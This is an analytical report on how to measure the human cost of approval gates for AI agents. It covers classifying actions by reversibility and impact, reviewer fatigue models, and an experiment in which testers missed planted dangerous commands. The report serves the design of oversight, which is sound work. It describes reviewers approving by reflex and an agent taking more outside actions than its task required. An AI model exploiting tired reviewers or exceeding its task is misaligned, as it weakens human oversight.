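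Ungated runtime is useful for deciding how many agents to run at once. If a run has $g$ gated actions and each takes $r$ to review, the average time between requests is $U/g$, and the fan-out formula becomes

$$FO = \frac{U}{g\,r} + 1$$

For the repair job, with 4 minutes of runtime and six 20-second approvals, this gives three agents before queueing, or 1.8 in Fast Mode. But each run takes 2 minutes of the developer's attention at either speed, so she can approve at most 30 runs an hour. Slower agents would let her supervise more of them at once without getting more work done.

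## The case for counting only consequential actions, or for using several measures at once

An agent can read 500 files without needing approval, while one that pays a supplier in its third step may need it immediately. If the need for approval depends on what an action does rather than on how long the run has lasted, then steps, human-equivalent hours and elapsed time are all indirect measures, and the horizontal axis of a cost curve should show the number of consequential actions.

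In the invented repair job, if only consequential actions needed approval, the developer would give one approval, for the push to the shared repository, instead of six. If the agent read forty files instead of four, the run would grow from 10 steps to 46, but she would still give only one approval.

### How rules turn a run into a count

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate as a series of checks. The software blocks any action that a "deny" rule covers, lets through any action that an "allow" rule covers, and sends whatever is left to a person. The rules sort actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action) and impact (how much damage it does if it is wrong). If a run has $n_k$ steps of class $k$, and the rules send a share $a_k$ of that class to a person, the number of gated actions is

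$$g = \sum_k a_k n_k$$

For reading, $a_k$ is usually zero.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a side effect irreversible if the software that runs the agent cannot restore the earlier state. Its examples include sending an email, posting to a public channel and deleting a file from a remote store that the software does not control. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A public message therefore stays irreversible even if the agent deletes it a minute later. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. By default, the agent must ask a person about tools in the three classes that are hardest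 to undo.

Impact has to be a separate test from reversibility, because an action can do harm without changing anything. When Anthropic had Claude score the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10, calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. A rule based only on reversibility might require approval for the deployment but not for retrieving the records.

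An action's class can also depend on what came before it. Once an agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software assigns the highest class to any later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The same web request may therefore need no approval at step 2 but require it at step 20. Actions can also become harder to undo over time. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the original state but destroyed a row that somebody had added since.

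### Seventy approvals or four

A simulation published in October 2026 shows what such rules could mean for the number of approvals. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated agents whose actions were 58% read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible. These shares are settings of the simulator, not measurements of real agents. For each action, the CASEL software chooses among letting it run, checking it automatically, trying it in an isolated copy of the system and asking a person. It can ask a person only about irreversible actions whose estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.55. It picks the option with the lowest value of

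$$J = \gamma\,p\,c + \lambda k + \mu q$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that the action is wrong and $c$ is the harm if it is. The factor $\gamma$ is the share of failures that remain after the chosen check, $k$ is the computing cost, $q$ is the cost of interrupting a person, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. Zhang and colleagues assume that human approval leaves 4% of failures and an automatic check leaves 42%. With the weights of their main comparison, approval becomes the better choice of the two when $pc$ exceeds about 0.05. An irreversible action with a harm of 0.8 therefore goes to a person if its chance of being wrong is above roughly 6%.

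A better model would need fewer approvals under this rule, even if it took the same irreversible actions. If one model gets a certain kind of payment wrong 10% of the time and its successor 3%, the software requests approval for the first model's payments but not the second's, though the number of consequential actions is the same.

In a 500-step run with these shares, 290 steps would be read-only, 140 reversible and 70 irreversible. If a person had to approve every irreversible action, the run would need 70 approvals. This is an upper limit, because CASEL sent only 8.7% of actions to a person, or about 44 in a run of this length. The other rules in the comparison that could use approval sent between 4.3% and 13.8%.

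Real agents may take far fewer irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public API appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 steps would include 4 irreversible actions. At 20 seconds each, approving 70 actions takes about 23 minutes and approving 4 takes 80 seconds.

The 0.8% figure needs several caveats. Claude labelled the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting them directly. They looked at single calls, so they could not see whether several harmless calls added up to something irreversible. The data came from one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where agents can do much of their work in files that are easy to restore. Sampling by call gives more weight to long runs than short ones. The researchers also could not separate real use from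 tests.

Waghmare and Sufi's figures fall between these extremes or above them, depending on the set of rules. They used 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, containing 8,761 tool calls, and counted how many calls each set of rules would have sent to a person.

| Rule or estimate | Share of steps | Approvals in 500 steps | Basis of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi, default rule | 21.7% | 109 | Recorded benchmark runs |
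| Zhang and colleagues, every irreversible action | 14% | 70 | Assumed |
| Waghmare and Sufi, high-severity actions only | 12.4% | 62 | Recorded benchmark runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, CASEL | 8.7% | 44 | Simulated |
| Anthropic, every irreversible action | 0.8% | 4 | Real API traffic, labelled by Claude |

The recorded runs averaged only about seven calls each, so scaling them to 500 steps is a rough extrapolation. All of them came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, on two benchmarks in which agents act for users or customers. Such agents change outside systems more often than coding agents do.

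The type of tool a coding agent calls isn't enough to identify consequential actions. *AgentLogs* (2026) collected 28.5 million tool calls from agents on GitHub, with an average of 45.6 per session. Operations on GitHub itself, such as commenting and reading issues, made up 3.8% of calls, or fewer than two per session. Another 37.4% were shell interactions, and a shell command can list a folder, push code or delete a database.

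The curve is also harder to fit when only a small share of steps needs approval. If 0.8% of steps need approval, independently of one another, about 85% of 20-step runs need none ($0.992^{20} \approx 0.85$). The test for a stable unit uses the logarithm of the cost, which is undefined when the cost is zero, so a researcher would need a method designed for counts, such as Poisson regression, and many more short runs. In practice the irreversible actions probably cluster in certain agents. An agent that answers customers sends messages all day, while one that tidies code may never send any, so an average over all agents describes neither well.

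### Who decides what is consequential?

The number of approvals depends on rules that differ between products. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code asks for approval of shell commands, Manus of terminal commands and ChatGPT Actions of calls to outside services. Several products also let users write their own rules. In Waghmare and Sufi's data, the same 8,761 calls produced 1,087 approvals under one set of rules and 1,904 under another, so the length of the runs cannot explain the difference.

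Counting consequential actions avoids this problem only if everyone defines "consequential" the same way, regardless of which actions their own rules send to a person, and people may not agree on a definition. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three raters sort 125 actions by a coding agent into safe, needing approval, and blocked. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The most cautious rater called 45 actions safe and the most pragmatic called 87. If a person had to review all the others, there would be 80 reviews under the first rater's labels and 38 under the second's.

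However, Turan's raters were a language model in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance), and most of the cases were chosen to be hard, such as installing an unfamiliar software package. The roles were meant to differ, so the figure cannot show how much real reviewers disagree. Human raters agreed more in *AURA-Eval* (2026), where three people independently judged whether 84 agent actions were safe. Their observed agreement was 0.889, and Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.759. The researchers had refined the instructions beforehand, which probably helped.

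When Waghmare and Sufi reviewed their own classes, Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the class already on file, 67 were higher and six were lower. Under the new ratings, 117 of the tools would need approval, compared with at most 85 under the old ones. Part of the gap comes from what counts as disclosure. The written definition ignores incidental notifications, such as an automatic email to a project's followers, but a reviewer who counts them will put the action in a higher class. The review was not an independent check, and a clearer definition might remove much of the disagreement.

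If one organisation is consistently twice as cautious as another, only the coefficient of its cost curve differs. If the first also grows more cautious as tasks get longer, the exponent differs too.

### Predicting the count, and where in the run it falls

Nobody knows before a run how many approvals it will need, though sometimes the task gives a good idea. An agent that has to send 30 invoices must take at least 30 irreversible actions, unless one call sends them all. The number of irreversible actions a task requires doesn't depend on the model, which is an advantage over steps. An agent can still take more actions than the task requires. In the renamed-account run, the agent made two outside changes although the task called for one message.

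Counting only consequential actions has the same problem as counting steps when one action combines several. A call that emails a thousand customers counts as one consequential action, the same as a call that emails one. Zhang and colleagues address this by raising the estimated harm with the number of records or the amount of money involved, but this produces a weighted score rather than a simple count.

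Forecasting from the first part of a run can also go wrong. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) divided runs into quarters and compared how often agents read or searched with how often they wrote files or executed commands. In several of the model and benchmark combinations, writing and executing rose from 20–40% of tool calls in the first quarter to 80–100% in the last. Suppose the share rises from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% over the four quarters of a 500-step run, and every such call needs approval. A forecast from the first quarter's 38 or so approvals would be about 150 for the whole run, but the total is 300. On tasks carried out mostly through the command line, the shares changed much less, because a shell command counted as executing even when it only listed files.

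The timing of a review also affects its cost. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, studied agents that wrote the related-work section of a research paper in ten stages, with three reviews along the way. A language model acted as the reviewer, and they measured cost as the length in tokens of the draft it had to read. Reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 cost 1,797 tokens, about 3.5 times the 511 tokens for reviews after stages 1, 2 and 3, even though the number of stages and reviews was the same.

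In a similar experiment with web pages, quality also depended on when the reviews came. The judge, again a language model, rated the pages 7.74 on a scale from 1 to 10 when the reviews came after stages 1, 3 and 6, and 6.58 when they came after stages 7, 8 and 9. If both the value and the cost of a review vary by stage, no measure of length can predict $G$ without the schedule. These reviews covered the whole draft, whereas an approval gate usually covers one action, so the effect on gates may be smaller.

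Counting only consequential actions also misses a large part of the harm. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the agents did nothing to a shared or outside system. A gate on outside changes would have required no approvals in those runs and brought no benefit. Most of the tasks were research questions, where the damage is a wrong answer. The count can therefore predict the reviewer's time but give an organisation little information about $R$ and $E$.

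### Several measures at once

Wang and colleagues conclude that "no single step count defines a long task". They list seven measures of a run's length: loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, elapsed time, changes to outside systems, participating agents and sessions. They call a task long if its outcome depends on remembering state, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. They point out that different tests are long by different measures. Runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple, while RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, gives agents a fixed time limit of up to eight hours.

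This argument suits gated cost because the terms of that cost have different causes. The number of gated actions largely determines the reviewer's active time $A$. The delay $D$ depends on when requests arrive and whether anyone is there to answer them. Rework depends partly on outside changes, since restoring the agent's own files doesn't recall an email. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An organisation could estimate each term from a measure of what causes it and add up the results.

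Using several measures at once requires more data. A power curve in one measure has two unknowns, a coefficient and an exponent, and a curve in all seven has eight. If the effect of one measure can depend on the level of another, there are also 21 pairs to consider. The measures tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If steps and hours have a correlation of 0.9 on logarithmic axes, estimating each exponent as precisely as with uncorrelated measures takes about five times as many runs, because the correlation multiplies the variance of each estimate by $1/(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 5.3$. A company with a few dozen timed runs can probably fit two measures, but not seven. It would also have to forecast every measure it used, and each forecast would add error.

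Tokens and money haven't yet appeared on the axis. Software can count tokens exactly, and the count includes the text a model produces while thinking, which the other measures leave out. Including that text is also the main weakness of counting tokens. Huang and Zhou give rough figures of 500 tokens for answering a simple question directly and 64,000 for extended deliberation on a hard one. The agent may send the same email after either, and the reviewer then has the same email to check. Vending-Bench runs similarly use millions of tokens but involve few difficult decisions. Counting only the tokens the reviewer has to read, as Luo and Ding do, is more promising, though it measures the work of a review and not the length of a run.

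Another problem with using money on the horizontal axis is that prices change. In Huang and Zhou's example, a query costs between $0.0015 and $0.19 depending on how much the model thinks, and a price cut would move every run to the left even though the work was the same. Money fits the vertical axis better, where it can combine the reviewer's wages, the cost of delay and the cost of repairs. It can also help sort actions by impact. A rule that lets an agent spend up to $50 without asking is easy to write, and two reviewers are unlikely to disagree about whether a payment exceeds the limit.

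## What takes the reviewer's time: the number of approvals or the work behind each one

If a reviewer needs about the same time for every approval, however much work it covers, her total time depends on the number of approvals, and steps or gated actions are the right unit. If larger pieces of work take longer to check, human-equivalent hours are the better unit. In the earlier comparison of models A and B, the stable unit changed depending on whether a reviewer needed 30 or 90 seconds to check one of B's larger actions.

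One formula covers both positions. Suppose a task of $h$ human-equivalent hours needs $g$ approvals, so each approval covers $h/g$ hours of work on average. If the time per approval grows as a power $e$ of that amount, so that $r = k(h/g)^e$ with a constant $k$, the reviewer's active time is

$$A = g\,r = k\,g^{1-e}\,h^{e}$$

When $e = 0$, only the number of approvals counts. When $e = 1$, only the hours count. For values in between, both matter.

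If a better model does the same tasks with half as many approvals, each covering twice as much work, somebody who counts approvals expects the reviewer's time to halve, while somebody who counts hours expects it to stay the same. If $e$ is 0.46, which fits the case where B's actions took 50 seconds to check, the time falls by about 31%.

Estimating $e$ requires comparing approvals that cover different amounts of work. Comparing long tasks with short ones can't reveal it, because a task with twice the hours and twice the approvals takes twice the reviewer's time whatever $e$ is.

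### Prompts that almost everyone approves

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of manual permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97%. Refusals fell from 7% to 3%, but Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure, and the models and the alternatives to manual approval changed in between.

A 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, though careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, and Anthropic thinks most of the prompts are for safe, routine commands. If users do approve by reflex, each approval takes a second or two whatever the command does, which would support counting approvals.

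Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, 13 times the rate for single actions. A plan covers much more work than a command, so this fits the view that people review more carefully when more depends on their decision. The higher rate doesn't prove it, since a developer may reject a sound plan just because she prefers another approach, and Anthropic doesn't publish how long either kind of decision takes.

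Developers' own accounts suggest that they inspect an agent's code more closely than its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The type of action mattered somewhat, with 21% often approving the reading of passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

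Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often. If those developers also hand over the largest pieces of work, the time per approval could fall as the work behind it grows. However, Wu and colleagues relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits and did not time their reviews.

### The test with 1,053 reviewers

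In Anthropic's August test, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command that the research vendor had placed among their permission prompts, and 13.6% of them refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Approving the command did no harm, because the vendor had changed only the text of the prompt.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Of the commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused only 6 and let the other 110 through. Anthropic was testing its own product, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

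The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed level, so the late commands were probably no harder to recognise. But the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't describe how the vendor chose when the command would appear. If the vendor didn't choose at random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

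The vendor recorded the decisions but, as far as Anthropic reports, not how long they took. If attention fades because people stop reading, the time per approval also falls, and total review time grows more slowly than the number of approvals. In an invented example, a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of her first 20 approvals and 5 seconds on each later one. Ten approvals then take 200 seconds and a hundred take 800. Ten times as many approvals take only four times as long, so review time grows roughly as the number of approvals to the power 0.6. A company looking at these times might conclude that long runs can be supervised quickly, when in fact the reviewer has nearly stopped supervising them.

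### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan puts this fatigue into a formula. The reviewer's reliability $\rho$ is the chance that she catches a dangerous action, and it depends on how many actions, $\ell$, she has reviewed:

$$\rho(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

$C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews she can do before her attention fades. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. At the 50th review she catches half, and from the 65th onwards she catches 20%. The formula has no term for rest, so taking a break doesn't restore her attention in this model.

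Turan simulated this reviewer on the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier. Fixed rules and a language model gave every action a risk score, and the software sent the actions above a threshold to the reviewer. Dangerous actions that score below the threshold run without review. Lowering the threshold sends more of them to the reviewer, who is tired by the time some of them arrive.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to her at the best threshold | Dangerous actions missed at that threshold | Dangerous actions missed if she reviews everything |
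|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two thirds. Turan says this follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that the formula's numbers are not fitted to people. Anthropic's testers did much worse than the formula allows. Even early in a session they caught 17%, while Turan's reviewer still catches 20% when exhausted. The relative decline fits the formula better. The testers' catch rate after 50 prompts was about 30% of their early rate, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 falls to 30% at her 60th review.

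The formula also depends on a choice of unit. Because $\ell$ counts reviews, approving a command that lists a folder tires the reviewer in the model as much as approving a 300-line script. If reading causes the fatigue, $\ell$ should count minutes or lines instead. A session of 60 approvals at 30 seconds each takes half an hour, as does a session of 15 approvals at 2 minutes each. In Turan's model with a capacity of 25, only the first session wears the reviewer out, but in a model that counted minutes, both would be equally tiring. Nobody seems to have compared such sessions using real reviewers.

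### Fewer interventions, more labour in each

Writing for METR in January 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention could take more labour. If each one takes twice as long, the reviewer saves no time. Kwa presents this as a reason not to equate a doubled time horizon with doubled automation, but he gives no measurements. He says that settling the question would require data on how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting, checking its output and writing code by hand on tasks of known length, perhaps from screen recordings or code editor logs.

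Anthropic has published counts that are relevant to half of the argument. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself classified the sessions by difficulty and success.

These figures don't include how long the interventions took, so they can't show whether the staff spent less effort on supervision. The total time would have stayed the same if the average intervention took about 1.6 times as long in December as in August, for instance 98 seconds instead of 60. That is quite possible if the easy interventions disappeared first, because losing the short ones raises the average even if no kind of intervention becomes harder.

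The reasons Claude Code stops give some support to Kwa. In a sample of 500,000 turns, which Claude classified, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval or confirmation. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Choosing between two database designs probably takes longer than approving a test run, so users may face more slow decisions as tasks become more complex. The agent raises these questions itself, not through an approval gate, but they take up the same person's time.

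In Anthropic's data from customers of its public API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude also made these judgements, and Anthropic's researchers found that it sometimes counted people as involved when they weren't, so the true shares are probably lower.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and experienced users, who give agents more independence, may bring a larger share of the complex tasks. If a complex task has ten times as many steps as a simple one, and involvement always means approval, the complex task needs only 7.7 times as many approvals, and the curve of approvals against steps has an exponent of about 0.89. If task length is the cause, every user's curve bends in this way.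 If experienced users are the cause, each user's curve could be a straight line, and only the pooled data would bend.

### Timings, and what they leave out

No published study appears to have measured how approval time varies with the size of the action or plan being approved. The closest is an experiment that varied the number of prompts, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 pass to the airport lounge.

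One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and sent the group the other ten, including all seven that nobody had asked for. A third group first wrote its own rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Group | Prompts per person | Total time | Time per prompt (calculated) | Unrequested actions blocked |
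|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 142.1 s | 7.9 s | 59.6% |
| Model screens actions first | 10.0 | 120.0 s | 12.0 s | 53.9% |
| Writes own rules | 10.9 | 128.8 s, including writing the rules | 11.8 s | 39.6% |

The screened group saw 44% fewer prompts than the group that approved everything, but spent only 16% less time. If both groups spent 12 seconds on each of the ten prompts they shared, the eight that the model removed took less than 3 seconds each. People seem to have passed quickly over the harmless actions and spent their time on the doubtful ones. This is evidence against a constant time per approval, but it doesn't support counting the hours of work behind each action either. Deciding whether to buy a lounge pass takes longer than approving a routine action because the answer is less obvious, even though buying the pass takes only a minute.

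The differences in time are uncertain because each group contained different people. Compared with approving everything, the 95% interval for the effect of writing rules on total time runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds added. That difference could be due to chance, and so could the 22 seconds saved by the screened group.

Reviews of finished code offer better evidence that size matters. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that somebody reviews before it is added, or merged. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) measured the effort spent on changes written by coding agents by counting reviews and comments. That count rose with the size of the change more clearly than time to merge had in earlier research. Time to merge is a poor measure of attention because it includes the hours a change waits in a queue. Counting reviews and comments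 doesn't measure time either, but a larger change does seem to require more of the reviewer.

Effort probably doesn't rise in full proportion to size. *DeputyDev* (2025), a paper by the makers of a code review tool, argues that each review has a fixed overhead, mostly from switching away from other work, which takes up a larger share of the time on small changes. The paper uses this overhead to explain why the tool reduced review time per line more than review time per change, but doesn't seem to measure it. The combined unit introduced earlier came from the same form, a fixed part plus a part that grows with the work. That form also agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that confirmations were 38% shorter when users had fewer recent actions to consider.

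At a permission prompt, however, the reviewer often can't see how much work there is to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files, and 31 involved approvals that told the user too little, with prompts that showed the command but not its effects. Approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it allows whatever code is in that file to run. One reviewer could approve that prompt in 3 seconds, while another who opens the file could spend 10 minutes on it. So if the time per approval stays level while the agent's actions grow, it may be because there is no more to check or because reviewers aren't checking the extra work.

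A reviewer who wants to check how agents reached an answer may have far more to read than the size of the task suggests. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a system of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, recorded in a log of 7,230 words. Reading the log at 240 words a minute takes about half an hour, which may well be longer than a person would need to answer the question. Review time in such cases depends on how much the agents write, which neither human-equivalent hours nor the number of approvals measures.

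Passi and Singh show why a reviewer might need to read an agent's log. In a biology laboratory, an agent that had to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies used data from only one. That fly happened to be typical, so the result passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only by tracing how the agent had reached its answer. A reviewer who checked only the number would have finished in seconds and missed it. The time needed to review the same output therefore depends on how closely the reviewer examines the work behind it.

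### Minutes and quality

The minutes a reviewer spends and the mistakes she catches may need different units. In the formula for gated cost, the minutes make up $A$ and the catches determine $E$. Anthropic's test concerns only catches, which seem to depend heavily on the number of earlier prompts. The evidence from pull requests concerns effort, which grows with the amount of work. Yan's experiment measured both, and they didn't change together. The group that wrote its own rules answered 39% fewer prompts than the group that reviewed every action, but its rate of blocking actions nobody had asked for was 20 percentage points lower. When prompted about one of those actions, its members approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

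Fatigue can't explain that result, since the group with more prompts did better. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The content of the request mattered more. Of the 34 people who decided on every request by hand, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 allowed a public post saying that the user was away.

The distinction between minutes and catches also helps interpret the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which developers read code carefully but approved actions with little checking. More than half (55%) said that large changes or changes across several files were hard to review, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Much of the time that grows with the amount of work therefore goes into reading the finished code. Whether that reading counts toward gated cost depends on where the gate is. If a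 developer would read the code anyway, only the prompts during the run count, and the number of approvals should predict their cost fairly well. If the gate is at the push to the shared repository and she reads the code because the gate requires it, the reading is part of gated cost, and human-equivalent hours should predict that cost better than the number of approvals.

Combining approvals shows the trade-off between their number and the work behind each one. Suppose an agent does work that would take a human two hours, and each approval takes 20 seconds plus 5 seconds for every minute of work behind it. The reviewer spends 30 minutes on 60 approvals that cover 2 minutes of work each, but 12 minutes on 6 approvals that cover 20 minutes each. In Turan's model with a capacity of 25, she catches on average 79% of the dangerous actions in the first case and all of them in the second.

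The second figure is almost certainly too good, because the model treats a 20-minute piece of work as no harder to judge than a 2-minute one. In the survey, 51% of developers said they found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and a larger piece can contain more such problems. An organisation could measure the effect by planting harmless but dangerous-looking requests of different sizes at different points in a session, as Anthropic's vendor did with one size, and recording each answer and how many seconds it took. It could then estimate $e$ from the times, and use the answers to tell whether reviewers miss more because they have seen many requests or because the requests are large.

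## Do the units convert into one another at steady rates?

The number of steps an agent takes per human-equivalent hour of work varies, and so does the time each step takes. Several groups have published agent runs measured in two or more units, and their data show how much these rates vary, though most of the groups weren't studying approvals. If both rates were constant, it would hardly matter whether a reviewer's time depends on the number of approvals or on the work behind them.

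### Seven models on the same hundred tasks

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same 100 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. Engineers wrote the tasks as change requests for real codebases, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The results don't include human times, but a given task would take a person the same number of hours whichever model attempts it. A model that takes five times as many steps as another on these tasks therefore also takes five times as many steps per human-equivalent hour.

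| Model | Score | Median steps | Median clock time | Seconds per step (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 160 | 80 min | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 33 | 36 min | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 127 | 56 min | 26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 166 | 40 min | 14 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 137 | 100 min | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 160 | 51 min | 19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 73 | 69 min | 57 |

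A step here is one model turn. Clock time runs from when the agent's isolated environment starts until it shuts down, including grading, so the last column is only approximate.

The number of steps varies between models by a factor of five. If the tasks took a person four hours each (a guess, for illustration), Gemini 3.8 Flash would take about 42 steps per human-equivalent hour and GPT-6 Astra about 8. Differences in ability don't explain the gap, since Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about equally well but Opus took almost five times as many steps. Within each model, runs with more steps scored about the same as runs with fewer.

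If the rules send one step in five to a person, a company that has measured Opus on this kind of work would expect 32 approvals per task, but after switching to Astra it would get about 7.

Clock time varies less than step count, by a factor of 2.8, because the models that use few steps spend longer on each one. It still doesn't follow step count closely. Gemini uses the most steps but finishes in 40 minutes, while Qwen uses fewer and takes 100 minutes.

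Part of the difference may come from the tools, because each model used its own provider's set. Astra has a single shell tool, and one shell command can do several things at once, whereas Gemini has seven tools. But Opus has only two and takes nearly as many steps as Gemini. Vrdoljak and colleagues also left out runs that hit the limit on steps or output, mostly from Gemini (55 runs) and Opus (27), so the counts for those two models are probably a little low.

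### Model calls and actions

Counting model calls can rank two agents in the opposite order from counting actions. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long web tasks, such as comparing products across several shops, and allowed at most 100 model calls per task. GPT-5.4 averaged 64.4 calls, 21% fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 81.3. But GPT-5.4 returned 2.03 actions per call on average, and once as many as 24, while Opus always returned exactly one. GPT-5.4 therefore took about 131 actions per task, 61% more than Opus. Opus reached the call limit on 39% of the tasks, so its average would be higher without the limit.

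Requiring approval for every action would therefore interrupt GPT-5.4 users more often than Opus users, and requiring it for every model call would do the reverse. GPT-5.4 often types a search query and presses Enter in one call, and a reviewer would probably prefer to approve those together.

Researchers also count steps differently. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* treats an agent's thought, its action and the result as three steps, whereas an earlier study by Bouzenia and Pradel counted all three as one iteration. The same run can therefore count as three times as long in one paper as in the other.

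Human actions are even harder to count. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* recorded an average of 5,831 mouse and keyboard actions per human attempt, or 981 after merging consecutive key presses and scrolls. Agents averaged 33.8 steps on the same 16 tasks, so one agent step corresponds to 173 human actions before merging and 29 after. Anyone combining step counts from different studies has to recount them from the logs first.

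### Scatter between tasks, drift between models

An unsteady conversion rate can be unsteady in two ways, which do different damage to a cost curve. Scatter is the variation between tasks, or between repeated runs of one task, around a model's usual rate. Drift is a change in the usual rate itself, for instance when a new model replaces the old one. If $\rho$ is the number of steps per human-equivalent hour in a single run, both fit into one line:

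$$\log \rho = \mu_m + \tau + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the usual value for model $m$, $\tau$ is how much this task differs from the usual one, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation from run to run. Averaging $N$ runs on different tasks shrinks the error from $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, but it doesn't reduce the differences in $\mu$ between models.

The programming results allow a rough comparison of the variation within a model and between models. The middle half of Opus 5.5's runs took 128 to 205 steps, and the middle half of Astra's took 26 to 44. In all seven models, the upper end of this range is 1.6 to 1.8 times the lower end. If the counts roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a typical run differs from its model's median by a factor of about 1.5. Fifteen runs on different tasks would then give the model's usual step count to within about 20%, and a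 hundred to within 8%. But a forecast for Astra based on Opus's runs would be wrong by a factor of almost five, however many runs it used.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports an average of 55.1 steps on 305 computer-use tasks, with a standard deviation of 33.4 and a range from 5 to 149. With that much spread, it takes about 140 runs to estimate the average to within 10%. Steps per human-equivalent hour may vary less than the number of steps per task, since some of the tasks contain more work than others. They may also vary more in a more diverse set of tasks.

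Variation in the conversion rate can also become a trend as models improve. Human annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* divided the tasks into subgoals. A subgoal that the agent completed took 6.2 steps on average, and one on which it made progress but didn't finish took 18.7. If an agent completes eight subgoals out of ten and gets stuck partway through the other two, the run takes about 87 steps. A better agent that completes all ten in 6.2 steps each needs 62, or 29% fewer for the same task. That overstates the saving somewhat, because the subgoals on which agents get stuck are probably harder and would take a better agent more than 6.2 steps.

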